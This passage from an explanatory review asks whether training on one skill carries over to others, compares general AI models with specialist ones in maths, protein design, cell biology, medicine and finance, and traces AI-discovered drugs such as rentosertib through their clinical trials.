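If shared reasoning steps explain transfer, a model might get better at mathematics without practising it. Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*. They used OLMo3-7B-Instruct-SFT, an open 7-billion-parameter model that had learned mathematics in earlier training but had not had RL. They trained it further only on four kinds of logic puzzle, such as one in which the player connects islands with bridges. They first trained it to imitate correct solutions from a stronger DeepSeek model, then used one of two versions of RL. One version rewarded correct answers and partial progress, and the other added a bonus for correct solutions that were unusual for the model.

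The table gives scores on OlymMATH-Hard, 100 very hard olympiad-style problems, and on AIME 2025, an American school competition. In the middle column, a problem counts as solved if any of 32 attempts is correct.

| Training on puzzles | OlymMATH-Hard, one attempt | OlymMATH-Hard, 32 attempts | AIME 2025, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 16% | 9.4% |
| Imitation | 2.7% | 23% | 27.0% |
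| Imitation, then ordinary RL | 2.8% | 29% | 29.6% |
| Imitation, then RL with the bonus | 3.2% | 36% | 28.5% |

The rise from 16% to 36% is too large to be due to a lucky choice of problems, and it means the model could solve problems it had rarely or never solved before. On a single attempt, however, it still failed about 97% of the time, so the 36% rate is useful mainly to someone who can check 32 answers and pick out the right one.

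Most of the improvement on a single attempt came from imitating a stronger model's solutions to puzzles, which raised the AIME score from 9.4% to 27.0%. This is some evidence against the view that imitation transfers badly. However, the starting model had hardly reasoned at length. Its attempts at OlymMATH-Hard contained an average of 2.8 labelled stretches of reasoning, compared with 19.6 after imitation. The model may have learned from the stronger model's solutions to keep working on a problem, which it might also have learned from solutions in another subject. Training a copy of the starting model to imitate the stronger model's answers to legal questions, for example, would show how much the puzzles mattered.

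Maniparambil and colleagues sorted the stretches into nine kinds, including calculating, checking, proposing a hypothesis and backtracking from a failed approach. After training to imitate puzzle solutions, the model began to propose hypotheses and backtrack in mathematics as well. Ordinary RL then roughly doubled the length of its longest runs of calculating, checking and setting up, but cut hypotheses by 70% and backtracking by 80%. By then the model usually started puzzles with the right approach, so changing direction seldom helped, but in hard mathematics the first approach is often wrong. The bonus restored much of the lost hypothesising and backtracking, and the researchers credit this for the further rise from 29% to 36%.

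The study provides thin evidence that the improvement came through backtracking, and much better evidence that training on puzzles can improve mathematics. With the bonus, the model solved 16 problems that the ordinary RL version missed, and it missed nine that the ordinary version solved. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 23% of the time. On the 16 problems, the patterns of hypothesis and backtracking were more common in successful attempts (three of 24) than in failures (eight of 488), but most of the successes lacked them.

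### Why benchmark scores rise together

Strong models do well at almost everything, and people sometimes infer transfer from this. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its statistical model gives each AI model a capability, *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *a*. It predicts a score of 1/(1 + e<sup>−*a*(*C* − *D*)</sup>), so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. One number can summarise many benchmarks because a model that does well on one usually does well on the others.

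Such an index is useful for comparing models and following progress, but it is not evidence of transfer, because more computing power and broader data can raise every score at once. The scores that Huan and colleagues list for one family of models show that this pattern can change when size stays the same.

| Model | Mathematics (MATH500) | Health-care examinations (HeadQA) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, raw | 27.4% | 28.2% |
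| Qwen2.5-7B, raw | 59.1% | 38.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 72.8% | 33.7% |
| OpenThinker2-7B | 88.4% | 31.0% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 90.0% | 26.3% |

The mathematics and health-care scores both rise between the two raw models, which differ in size. The last three models all have 7 billion parameters, and both OpenThinker models started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Across these three, the mathematics score rises while the health-care score falls, so someone who looked only at the raw models could have wrongly expected more mathematics to bring better medical answers. The training did not damage everything outside mathematics, since scores on graduate-level science rose from 23.4% to 47.6% and then 66.8%.

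### Newer results and frontier models

Studies from later in 2026 also give mixed results. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), published in June, describes a 35-billion-parameter model that learns to predict how a computer system will respond to an action. RL on text commands alone raised its score by 14.2 points on those commands, 11.5 on software engineering, 11.8 on web search and 5.0 on calls to other tools. The paper attributes these gains to general knowledge of how such systems behave. But the gains appeared within the first ten steps of RL, and the model had not trained on this kind of prediction before, so it may instead have been learning what a good prediction looks like, which would raise its scores in all four domains.

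*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (October 2026) reports training a model to find counterexamples that a program could check. The model's accuracy on school-level word problems rose from 83% to 88% after reinforcement learning, but was 82% after imitation alone. The result is cleaner than most because the researchers repeated the training four times and excluded problems from the test, and the starting model already formatted its answers correctly. However, the transfer is from one kind of mathematics to another.

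*Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (November 2026) reported weaker results. It tested whether models revise their conclusions when the supporting evidence is withdrawn. Training in one of four domains produced larger and more consistent gains in that domain than in the other three, and the researchers conclude that the models did not learn a general procedure for revising beliefs. Training on the domains one after another improved performance across several of them, though the models sometimes forgot part of what they had learned earlier.

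None of these experiments used a frontier model such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, and there are reasons to think such models could transfer skills either more or less than the models tested. In *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues trained models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on problems about cause and probability. RL generalised better than imitation only for some combinations of model size and training problems, and only when the model was already fairly competent. Frontier models are far more competent, so the same training may improve them on a wider range of tasks. If Cheng and colleagues are right about pre-training, broader pre-training should also give models more ability for RL to draw out.

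Frontier models have already had a great deal of reinforcement learning, so they may resemble the models that Hu and colleagues trained, which had already learned the generally useful habits and gained little outside the subject they practised. Hu and colleagues also found no clear trend towards wider transfer in larger models when they compared models of different sizes from the same families, although some of those pairs also differed in their starting models.

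The exact gains and losses in small models are therefore a poor guide to what a frontier laboratory would find. The broad pattern of dependable gains close to the training material and irregular ones further away is more likely to hold, because it appears across several model families and matches the results for people. That pattern favours training a specialist model directly on its own subject. It does not show how much general training the model should have first, because all of these researchers began with models that had already learned from a wide range of text.

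## Specialised and general systems compared on the same tasks

None of those experiments compared a finished specialist with a finished generalist. Goldfeder and colleagues predict that the specialist will do better at its own task, because a general system has to divide limited capacity among unrelated tasks. They rely partly on a theorem about search and learning. Stein's paradox, by contrast, is a reason to pool data.

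### No free lunch

David Wolpert and William Macready published the "no free lunch" theorem for search in 1997. Searching might mean looking through a list of molecules for the one that binds best to a target. A search algorithm tests one molecule at a time, never repeats a test, and uses the scores so far to choose the next molecule. If we average over every possible way of assigning scores to the molecules, any two algorithms do equally well:

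Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*) = Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *b*), summing over every function *f*

Here *f* assigns a score to each molecule, *m* is the number of tests, *d* is the list of scores from those tests, and *a* and *b* are the two algorithms. On this average, an algorithm that follows up promising leads does no better than one that picks molecules at random.

A similar result holds for learning. Suppose a laboratory has tested two of three similar proteins, and both bind to a target. Two rules fit these results, one in which the third protein also binds and one in which it doesn't. If both rules are equally likely, a program that predicts similar proteins will behave alike is no more likely to be right about the third than a program that predicts the opposite.

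But the two rules are not equally likely, because proteins with similar sequences usually have similar shapes. The first program will therefore do better far more often in a real laboratory. The theorem gives equal weight to every possible problem, even though the vast majority have no pattern and hardly anybody needs to solve them.

Goldfeder and colleagues correctly conclude that an algorithm succeeds by fitting its target problem. However, the theorem does not determine how many useful problems a single set of assumptions can fit. It also applies to narrow methods as much as broad ones, since AlphaFold's training method would do no better than guessing when averaged over all possible problems. They add that if a system divides a finite amount of energy among more and more tasks, each task's share approaches zero. But not every task needs its own share, since a model that has learned division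 can use it for both drug doses and tax returns.

### How tasks compete for a model's capacity

Training one model on several tasks can make it perform worse when the tasks work best with different values of the same parameters. For example, a model might have a single parameter, *w*, with a penalty of (*w* − 1)² on a protein task and (*w* − 3)² on a laundry task. Two separate models could set *w* to 1 and 3 and have no penalty. A shared model has the lowest total penalty when *w* is 2, with a penalty of 1 on each task. At *w* = 2, the slopes of the protein and laundry penalties are 2 and −2. These cancel out, so training stops, even though each task would have a lower penalty with a different *w*.

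A second parameter would solve the problem if the model used one for proteins and the other for laundry. Large language models can do something similar with a mixture-of-experts design, in which some layers contain many separate blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small router selects which experts process each token. With 64 experts of 100 million parameters each and one expert per token, the model stores 6.4 billion expert parameters but uses only 100 million for each token. Training on a laundry token then changes the experts that processed it but not the others.

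Goldfeder and colleagues call routing a "technological acknowledgment" of the limits of sharing, and argue that models with routing perform best because they specialise internally. However, the experts do not necessarily specialise by topic. When Mistral AI examined its Mixtral model in 2024, it found no obvious link between the topic of a text and the experts that processed it; papers on biology and philosophy, for example, went to much the same experts. All tokens also pass through shared layers. Routing therefore eases competition between tasks without turning the model into a collection of separate specialists. Extra size seems to ease this competition too, since Longpre and colleagues found that adding languages did less harm to larger models.

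### Stein's paradox

Stein's paradox is the strongest formal argument for pooling. Suppose five laboratories each measure a different, unrelated quantity once, and every measurement has random error with a variance of 1. They observe 2, 1, −1, 0.5 and 1.5. The obvious estimate of each quantity is the measurement itself. In 1956 Charles Stein showed that for three or more quantities there is a method with a lower expected total squared error, whatever the true values are. He and Willard James published a formula for it in 1961:

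estimate = (1 − (*p* − 2)/*S*) × observation

Here *p* is the number of quantities and *S* is the sum of the squared observations, 4 + 1 + 1 + 0.25 + 2.25 = 8.5. The shrinkage factor is therefore 1 − 3/8.5, or about 0.65. Multiplying each observation by this factor gives estimates of about 1.29, 0.65, −0.65, 0.32 and 0.97.

Shrinking helps because random errors usually leave the observations, as a group, too far from zero. On average, the errors add 1 to the square of each observation and 5 to *S*. The expected total squared error is 5 for the obvious estimates and 5 minus 9 times the average value of 1/*S* for the James–Stein estimates. If all the true values are zero, the average of 1/*S* is 1/3, and the expected error falls to 2. If the squares of the true values add up to 1,000, the expected error falls by only about 0.01. Pooling never raises the expected total error, but reduces it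 substantially only when the true values are fairly close to the point towards which the formula shrinks the estimates.

The guarantee covers only the total error, so shrinking can make the estimate of a single quantity worse. Suppose the true values are 2.2, 0.4, −0.4, 0.2 and 0.6. Shrinking then reduces the total squared error from 1.66 to 1.10, but the squared error on the first quantity rises from 0.04 to 0.82. If the first number measures how well a company's drug binds to its target, the company would have got a better estimate by ignoring the other four laboratories. This example uses a single set of measurements, but the expected error for one unusual quantity can also rise.

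El-Mhamdi and colleagues present the paradox as a compelling argument for general systems but point out two limits. It does not account for computation, and a general estimator may need far more of it than several specialised ones. It also assumes that all the data are safe to learn from. If somebody changed the fifth observation from 1.5 to 100, *S* would be about 10,006 and the shrinkage factor would be almost exactly 1, so the other four estimates would lose nearly all the benefit of pooling. In other methods, a corrupted dataset could make every estimate worse.

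### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that methods which make good use of growing computing power eventually beat methods built on people's knowledge of a domain. In chess, for example, programs that mainly searched huge numbers of positions overtook early programs built on what strong players knew. People who favour very large general models often cite this history.

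Goldfeder and colleagues accept Sutton's observation but deny that it counts against specialisation. As computing power grows, developers will need to know less about proteins to build a system that predicts their shapes, but the system will still benefit from training specifically on proteins. AlphaZero illustrates this distinction, because DeepMind gave it no human strategy but still trained a separate network for each game.

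Work on proteins also supports the distinction. While developing GPT-4b micro, a specialised protein model, OpenAI found that larger models trained on larger datasets improved predictably, much as language models do, so specialists can benefit from scale too. But focusing on the narrowest possible domain may be a mistake. In an interview summarised by the technology podcast Latent.Space, Alex Rives, head of science at the research organisation Biohub, explained why its protein structure model ESMFold2 can beat systems specialised for predicting how antibodies attach to their targets. ESMFold2 is more specialised than GPT-6 but more general than an antibody model. For a company working on antibodies, the best training data may cover proteins of every kind.

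### Proteins and laundry

Goldfeder and colleagues consider it "highly unlikely" that an AI that folds both proteins and laundry will outperform a specialist at either task. They allow an exception if the general system recovers specialisation internally, for example through routing or separate submodels. Without some limit, this exception would make the prediction impossible to refute, since anyone could attribute a general model's better result to specialisation inside it. A fair test should count a system as general if one trained model does both tasks, however it is organised internally.

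Researchers also have to decide what to hold equal. They could train both systems with the same total amount of computation, so that the general one uses part of it on laundry. This would show how best to divide a fixed amount of computation. Or they could give both the same protein training and add laundry training to only one, which would show whether the laundry training helps or hurts performance on protein tasks. Most published comparisons do neither. They compare whatever systems are available, which is useful to a buyer but weak evidence about why one system performed better.

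General language models and specialist protein models have now been used for several of the same tasks. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported laboratory evidence that proteins designed with GPT-6.2 bound to five targets. These were minibinders, very small proteins meant to attach to a chosen spot on a larger one. GPT-6.2 worked out their three-dimensional shapes by reasoning and by writing and running ordinary code. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*, a specialist model, SolubleMPNN, then chose amino acid sequences to fit the shapes, two others, Boltz-2 and ESMFold2, filtered the candidates, and OpenAI's partner Onava made and tested 322 of them.

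The table compares GPT-6's results with those of specialist models. The task in MotifBench is to design a protein around a given structural feature, and docking means predicting how a small molecule binds to a protein. A TM-score measures how well a predicted shape matches the real one, from 0 to 1.

| Task | Measure | OpenAI's model | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minibinder design | Designs that bound | 10.9% (GPT-6.2, with specialist help) | 19% (RFdiffusion, in an earlier experiment) |
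| MotifBench | Designs that met structural criteria | 43.7% (internal model) | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Docking, PoseBusters set | Score | 93% (GPT-6.2) | 50% (DiffDock-L) |
| Docking, Scarpino set | Score | 92% (GPT-6.2) | 60% (DiffDock-L) |
| Shape from sequence alone | Average TM-score | 0.38 (best internal model) | 0.93 (ESMFold2) |

The specialist wins easily in the last row, which is the task that made AlphaFold famous. A TM-score below about 0.5 usually means that the predicted structure has the wrong overall fold. As of November 2026, Goldfeder and colleagues' prediction therefore holds for protein folding itself, though it would have been wrong if they had extended it to every task involving proteins.

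The design results are less clear. Of GPT-6.2's 322 designs, 35 bound their targets, a rate of 10.9% with a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points either way. Of those 35, 18 were for one target, IL-17A, and only one was for TrkA. The 19% figure comes from RFdiffusion's original paper, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 notes in *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026). That experiment used a different procedure and shared only three of its five targets with OpenAI's. Those three, PD-L1, IL-7Rα and TrkA, account for nine of GPT-6.2's 35 successes. On MotifBench, GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion, and only OpenAI's newer internal model beat RFdiffusion.

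GPT-6.2 did better when OpenAI gave it a known structure and asked for a new amino acid sequence, which is easier than starting from nothing because a shape that works is already known. According to Faisal, 85% of its designs for the protein MDM2 bound, as did 62% of those for VEGF-A. Among the antibody fragments it redesigned, 128 of 182 in one group and 179 of 272 in another still bound to their targets.

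The general model did best on docking, though some of its advantage may come from memorisation, since OpenAI notes that the test structures were public. DiffDock-L is also a fairly weak baseline; Google DeepMind reported about 76% for AlphaFold 3 on PoseBusters in 2024. In its work on GPT-4b micro, OpenAI cautioned that computed scores for protein models often have limited value, because better scores may not make a model more useful in the laboratory.

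None of these comparisons controlled for differences in data or computing power. GPT-6 had far more training of every kind, while the specialised models were trained mainly on proteins and molecules. The specialised models also cost much less to run. ESMC-6B, the protein language model that Biohub released alongside ESMFold2, has about 6 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up roughly 12 gigabytes and fit on one graphics processor.

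The gap between general and specialised systems is smaller when they rank protein variants. *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence* (2026) summarises PG-LLM, a benchmark that gave thirteen general models a natural protein sequence, a description of a laboratory test and a list of altered sequences. The models had to rank the altered sequences by how well each would perform in the test, without tools or information about the protein's structure. Across 276 tasks, the best general model beat most specialised models that use only sequences but did worse than the leading specialised model.

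Specialists are still improving at this task. In *ProteinGym*, which supplied 217 of the tasks, researchers score a ranking by its Spearman correlation with the measured ranking. The correlation is 1 when the two orders are identical and about 0 when the order is random. *A General Harness for Protein Foundation Model Fitness Prediction* (2026) reports a new best average of 0.556, up by 0.038. The same paper describes a harness, or software surrounding the model, that improved the predictions of all 71 model configurations tested, by an average of 0.068. Harnesses matter for specialists as well as for models like GPT-6 Astra, so a fair comparison should give both an equally good one.

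Tu and Chen found that two general-purpose models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, could predict the next amino acid in little-studied proteins about as well as dedicated protein language models. Earlier Claude models did less well, and models from other companies showed little or no such ability. It is hard to tell where this skill comes from. If it came simply from being good at language and reasoning, one would expect other strong models to have it too. The difference may instead come from how many protein sequences each company included in training, in which case these Claude models are partly specialised for proteins. Anthropic could test this by training a copy without the sequences.

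### Mathematics

Purpose-built provers write proofs in a formal language such as Lean, and a computer checks every step. In July 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 28 of 42 points. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and the systems took up to three days on some of them. A year later, a version of Google's general-purpose Gemini model solved five of that year's six problems, scoring 35 points. It read the questions and wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit.

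The two years' problems were different, but ByteDance's specialised Seed-Prover attempted the same 2025 problems as Gemini. It fully proved four during the contest and a fifth after a longer search, matching the total for Gemini, the general model, which was faster. Seed-Prover's advantage was that a computer had checked its proofs, whereas Gemini's needed human graders.

This comparison did not match the systems' data or computing power. Google had also given its general model extra reinforcement learning on theorem-proving, a collection of worked solutions and some hints for the contest, so it may even have had more mathematical training than the specialised system. The result is therefore better evidence for adapting a general model to mathematics than for leaving it entirely general.

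General models have since taken over much of the formal work too. Researchers designed specialised provers for jobs like Fable 5.2's formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem and Astra's verification of the Navier–Stokes proof. The proof checker is still a narrow program, but a general model that can use it can now check its proofs with the certainty that used to distinguish specialised provers. The proteins-and-laundry prediction probably does worst in mathematics, since one model now writes emails and proves theorems at a very high level.

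### Predicting the effects of changing genes

In cell biology, simple models have matched or outperformed much broader ones. Scientists can switch a gene on or off in a cell, which they call a perturbation, and measure how the activity of thousands of other genes changes. Predicting these changes could help them choose drug targets without running every experiment. Several groups have built foundation models to make these predictions. The models first learn from measurements of millions of cells and then train on a smaller set of perturbations.

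Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders compared five foundation models and two other deep-learning models with simple baselines in *Nature Methods* in 2025. One test used 124 pairs of genes that had been switched on together. The models trained on single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the other half. The baseline added the separate effects of the two genes. If switching on gene A raised another gene's activity by 2 units and switching on gene B raised it by 1, the baseline predicted a rise of 3. Every deep-learning model's predictions were further from the actual gene activity than the baseline's.

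They also tested the models on genes whose perturbations were not in the training data. *How Far Can Linear Go?* (2026) notes that a linear model, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds the results, matched or beat the deep and foundation models. Training on large collections of ordinary cells helped little, while training on other perturbation experiments helped more. Hernandez and colleagues saw a similar pattern with programming languages.

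The result is stronger here because the foundation models had more resources. All the models had the same perturbation data, but the foundation models also had their pre-training and far more computing power, and they still performed worse than a method that runs quickly on an ordinary computer.

*Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) still reports that these models do not consistently beat simpler baselines, and one of its experiments helps explain why people disagree about them. In simulated cells with 128 genes, one model's predictions could be used to identify which perturbation had occurred with an accuracy of 0.962, but its average error across all the genes was larger than if it had always predicted the average response. The model may therefore be useful for finding which cells received the same treatment, but it is unsuitable for estimating the size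 of each change.

*Harmonised benchmarking of foundation models for single-cell and spatial transcriptomics* (2026) found that no design was best on every dataset and measure. GenePT-w and scELMo, which were among the stronger methods on some datasets, represent each gene with numbers that a language model derived from text. General knowledge from biological writing may therefore help with this task, even where pre-training on millions of cells has given disappointing results.

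These results favour narrow methods for one important task, but they are weak evidence about models like GPT-6. A cell foundation model is broad only within biology, and its failure may reflect noisy data or a poor training objective. The comparison shows that a broader, larger model may do no better than a simple rule when the rule captures most of what can be learned from the available data.

### Medicine and finance

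In 2025, Google released MedGemma 27B, a version of its general model Gemma 3 27B with further medical training. On MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing examinations, MedGemma scored 87.7% and the original model 74.9%. Both have 27 billion parameters and cost about the same to run, but MedGemma's training used more data and computing power. The comparison did not include a copy of Gemma given the same amount of extra training on other material.

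Larger general models still scored higher. DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model, was about 3 points ahead of Google's MedGemma, though Google estimated that MedGemma cost roughly a tenth as much to run. Later the same year, researchers at Emory University measured 95.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5. A hospital that wanted the most accurate answers to such questions would have chosen a general model, but one with a tight budget or a need to keep patients' data on its own computers had good reason to choose MedGemma.

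A 2025 comparison in finance had a similar result. Fin-R1, a financial model with 7 billion parameters from a group at Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, averaged 75.2 points across five tests. DeepSeek-R1, which uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, averaged 78.2. Fin-R1 scored higher on two tests of calculation from company reports, by 76 to 71 and 85 to 82, and had trained on problems from the same collections as those tests. It scored 7 to 9 points lower on the other three.

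Fin-R1's developers also used DeepSeek-R1 to train the specialist, on about 60,000 examples of reasoning that they had collected from the larger model and then filtered. Training Fin-R1 therefore cost little, partly because someone else had already paid to build a strong general model.

Frontier companies now build specialised models in the same way. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* describes a model for life-science research that draws on the coding and tool use of the general GPT-5.5. In April 2026 an earlier version scored 75.1% on BixBench, a test of biological data analysis, compared with 73.2% for GPT-5.4. On a test of 300 questions, a score near 75% has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so a gap of 1.9 points would not be convincing. On this evidence, most of Rosalind's ability came from the general model, though specialisation may add more on tasks that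 BixBench does not cover.

In these cases, specialising helped most when the starting model was small. MedGemma scored nearly 13 points higher than its base model, while Rosalind scored less than 2 points higher than its general contemporary. This may be partly because strong models have less room to improve on most examinations, but the tests are too different to give a reliable trend.

### General models that direct specialist tools

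Many laboratories combine the two kinds of system, most simply by letting a general language model call specialist programs. Anthropic describes one example, Biomni, a Stanford University system that gives a Claude-powered agent access to hundreds of biomedical tools and datasets. Researchers make requests in plain English, and the agent chooses which tools to use.

Claude has also directed campaigns to design proteins. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports binders for 14 of 15 targets. Depending on the setup, 22% to 35% of the designs bound, compared with the 10% to 15% that Anthropic considers typical of such campaigns. pharmaphorum's *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task* reports that when the models worked on all 15 targets in one session, 26.7% of Mythos Preview's designs and 22.6% of Opus 4.8's bound. Some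 of the targets had been used in design competitions, and Claude improved on many of the competition results, which are a fairer comparison than an industry average.

Success varied greatly between targets. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that none of 90 designs for maltose-binding protein bound to it. Opus 4.8 succeeded against TNFα, a protein that several anti-inflammatory drugs block, but the more capable Mythos Preview failed, and Anthropic did not know why.

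Researchers have to run the same specialist tools without a general model directing them to find out how much the model contributes. *Designing Protein Structures from Natural Language* (2026) made this comparison for 20 targets. In one condition, Claude Opus 4.6 researched each target and wrote 200 specifications for a specialist generator to follow. In the other, the generator received only the target's structure, a range of lengths and a fixed set of places to bind. One leading generator, BoltzGen, scored about the same with or without Claude. The score was a computed estimate of confidence that the two proteins would fit together, so laboratory tests might have shown a difference.

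BoltzGen's limited controls may have been part of the problem, since a general model can help a specialist system only with information that system can use. For example, BoltzGen cannot accept a request for a certain area of contact between the two proteins, so Claude could not pass on a decision about it. The paper's own generator, Prompteina, takes instructions in ordinary language and scored higher than BoltzGen did in either arm.

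Other hybrids join the models internally. Arc Institute's *BioReason-Pro* predicts what a protein does by feeding numerical representations from ESM3, a specialist protein model, into Qwen3, a general language model. Qwen3 can then write out its reasoning about the protein's parts and likely partners. Because ESM3 had already been trained on millions of sequences, Arc Institute did not have to teach a language model protein biology from scratch. *AMix-2* (2026) goes further and uses one set of tokens for both text and proteins, with the aim of replacing separate models for separate tasks.

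Hybrid systems give some support to both sides. Specialists still do work that general models do badly, and the gap between 0.38 and 0.93 in predicting shapes is a strong reason to keep building them. Goldfeder and colleagues recommend combining the strongest available specialists. Belova and colleagues propose coordinating specialists with a small general model. They argue that this would save energy, because only the relevant specialists run for each request, and that developers could replace one specialist without retraining the rest. Their proposal depends on a small model being enough for the coordination, whereas Anthropic's campaign used two of the largest and most expensive general models of their time.

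An experiment could distinguish between these claims by keeping the targets and specialist tools fixed and changing only the system that directs the tools. If a small model or an ordinary script produced as many binders as Mythos Preview, most of the credit would belong to the specialist tools, and laboratories could do without the frontier model. If the hit rate fell sharply, the best specialised system for designing proteins would include a very capable general one.

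## Drug discovery: what AI has delivered so far

A protein that binds its target in a laboratory, like those that Claude and GPT-6.2 helped to design, is still a long way from being a medicine. Developing a drug can cost $2.6 billion and take up to 15 years, according to an estimate cited in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026). No AI-discovered drug had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as of 18 November 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The candidate closest to approval is awaiting a decision, and people disagree about whether AI discovered it.

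### From target to approval

Researchers first choose a target, usually a protein whose activity they think drives a disease. AI programs can rank thousands of proteins by combining measurements of diseased tissue with findings from published papers. Chemists then look for a molecule that blocks or changes the target. Software can propose new molecules and predict how tightly they will bind, so chemists have to make fewer of them. A good molecule also has to reach the right part of the body, last long enough to work and not affect other proteins.

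Researchers test the best molecules on cells and animals. AI can predict some of the results, such as whether a molecule is likely to damage the liver, which helps them decide what to test first. The company then picks one molecule, the preclinical candidate, for the last safety studies before human trials. The table gives the FDA's rough figures for those trials, as AIAIAI.FYI lists them.

| Phase | People | Main question | Length | Drugs that move on |
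|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | Several months | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Does it seem to work? | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | Does it beat existing treatment or a placebo, and is it safe in a large group? | 1 to 4 years | About 25% to 30% |

AI has done less to change this stage. Companies use it to choose patients and to predict which trials will succeed, but a trial that measures the effect of a year's treatment still takes at least a year. If phase 3 goes well, the company applies to the regulator for approval.

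### Rentosertib

Rentosertib is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a progressive scarring of the lungs. Half of patients die within about two to four years of diagnosis, and existing drugs can only slow the disease. Its developer, Insilico Medicine (2026), used AI to find both the drug's target and the molecule itself.

A program called PandaOmics searched for the target by combining data from scarred lung tissue with papers, patents and trial reports. *The Millennia-Long Development of Drugs Associated with the 80-Year-Old Artificial Intelligence Story* explains that PandaOmics relies partly on pre-trained transformers, the type of network behind large language models. The researchers also filtered the results for proteins that a small, patentable molecule could probably block. TNIK ranked first in a search limited to kinases, a family of enzymes that switch other proteins on or off.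 According to AIAIAI.FYI, a lead investigator says nobody had linked TNIK to fibrosis before.

A second program, Chemistry42, generated molecules to block the enzyme TNIK. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes how the program used the structure of part of the enzyme to propose molecules that could form a hydrogen bond at a particular point. The molecules also had a water-repelling part to fill a deep pocket nearby. Insilico Medicine reports that it usually makes and tests only 60 to 200 molecules in each drug programme.

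Insilico Medicine's paper in *Nature Biotechnology*, *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, reports that getting from target discovery to a preclinical candidate took roughly 18 months. The company gives 2.5 to 4 years as the usual time for early drug discovery, and *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* gives 3 to 5. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* advises caution about the 18 months and a reported cost of only $150,000, because both figures come from the industry. The TNIK inhibitor then passed a phase 1 trial in 78 healthy people.

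The phase 2a trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, was small but well designed. Researchers at 22 sites in China randomly assigned 71 patients to a placebo or to one of three doses: 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day, or 60 mg once a day. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew which treatment each patient received, and patients kept taking their usual medicines during the 12-week treatment. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Study Evaluating INS018_055 Administered Orally to Subjects With Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis (IPF)*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, lists safety and tolerability as the primary objective. Lung function was a secondary measure.

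Doctors measure lung function as forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. Patients who took 60 mg once a day gained an average of 98.4 mL, while those on the placebo lost 20.3 mL. AJMC, a journal of managed care, gives 95% confidence intervals of 10.9 to 185.9 mL for the first group and −116.1 to 75.6 mL for the second. The difference between the groups is 118.7 mL, more than the 80 mL or so that TechBio 3.0 gives as the smallest improvement that matters to patients. But the two intervals imply a margin of error of about 130 mL either way, so by this rough calculation the trial cannot rule out that the drug did no better than the placebo. This comparison also uses the best of three dosing schedules, which tends to overstate a drug's effect.

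The results for coughing are hard to interpret too. GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, reports that patients on 60 mg once a day improved by two points on a cough questionnaire compared with the placebo group, but that patients on 30 mg twice a day did not improve meaningfully. Both groups took the same total amount each day. Taking it all at once might work better, but with about 18 patients in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance. Insilico Medicine reports similar rates of side effects in all four groups. AJMC reports that liver toxicity and diarrhoea were the side effects that most often led patients to stop treatment.

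Companies often run a larger phase 2b trial to settle questions like these. Insilico instead went straight to phase 3 in China, as Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reports. The first patient received a dose in September 2026. The trial will compare rentosertib with a placebo for a year in about 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres, and AIAIAI.FYI reports that the registry lists October 2029 as the estimated date for the main results. A separate phase 2a trial in the United States may provide evidence sooner. FDAAA TrialsTracker's *NCT05975983* lists a completion date of February 2026 and a deadline of the end of February 2027 for reporting results.

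Proffitt (2026) reports in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* that Insilico's timetable allows for approval in September 2030. The company identified TNIK at the end of 2019, so the whole process will have taken nearly eleven years even if everything goes well. By the company's own comparison with conventional discovery, AI saved one to two and a half years. Alex Zhavoronkov, Insilico's chief executive, told Proffitt that once a company has its candidate, "you're moving with the speed of traffic".

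### Zasocitinib

The evidence that zasocitinib works is much stronger. The drug is a pill for plaque psoriasis, an immune disease that causes scaly skin patches, and it blocks TYK2, a protein that passes on inflammatory signals. Nimbus Therapeutics discovered the drug, and Takeda later bought it for an initial $4 billion.

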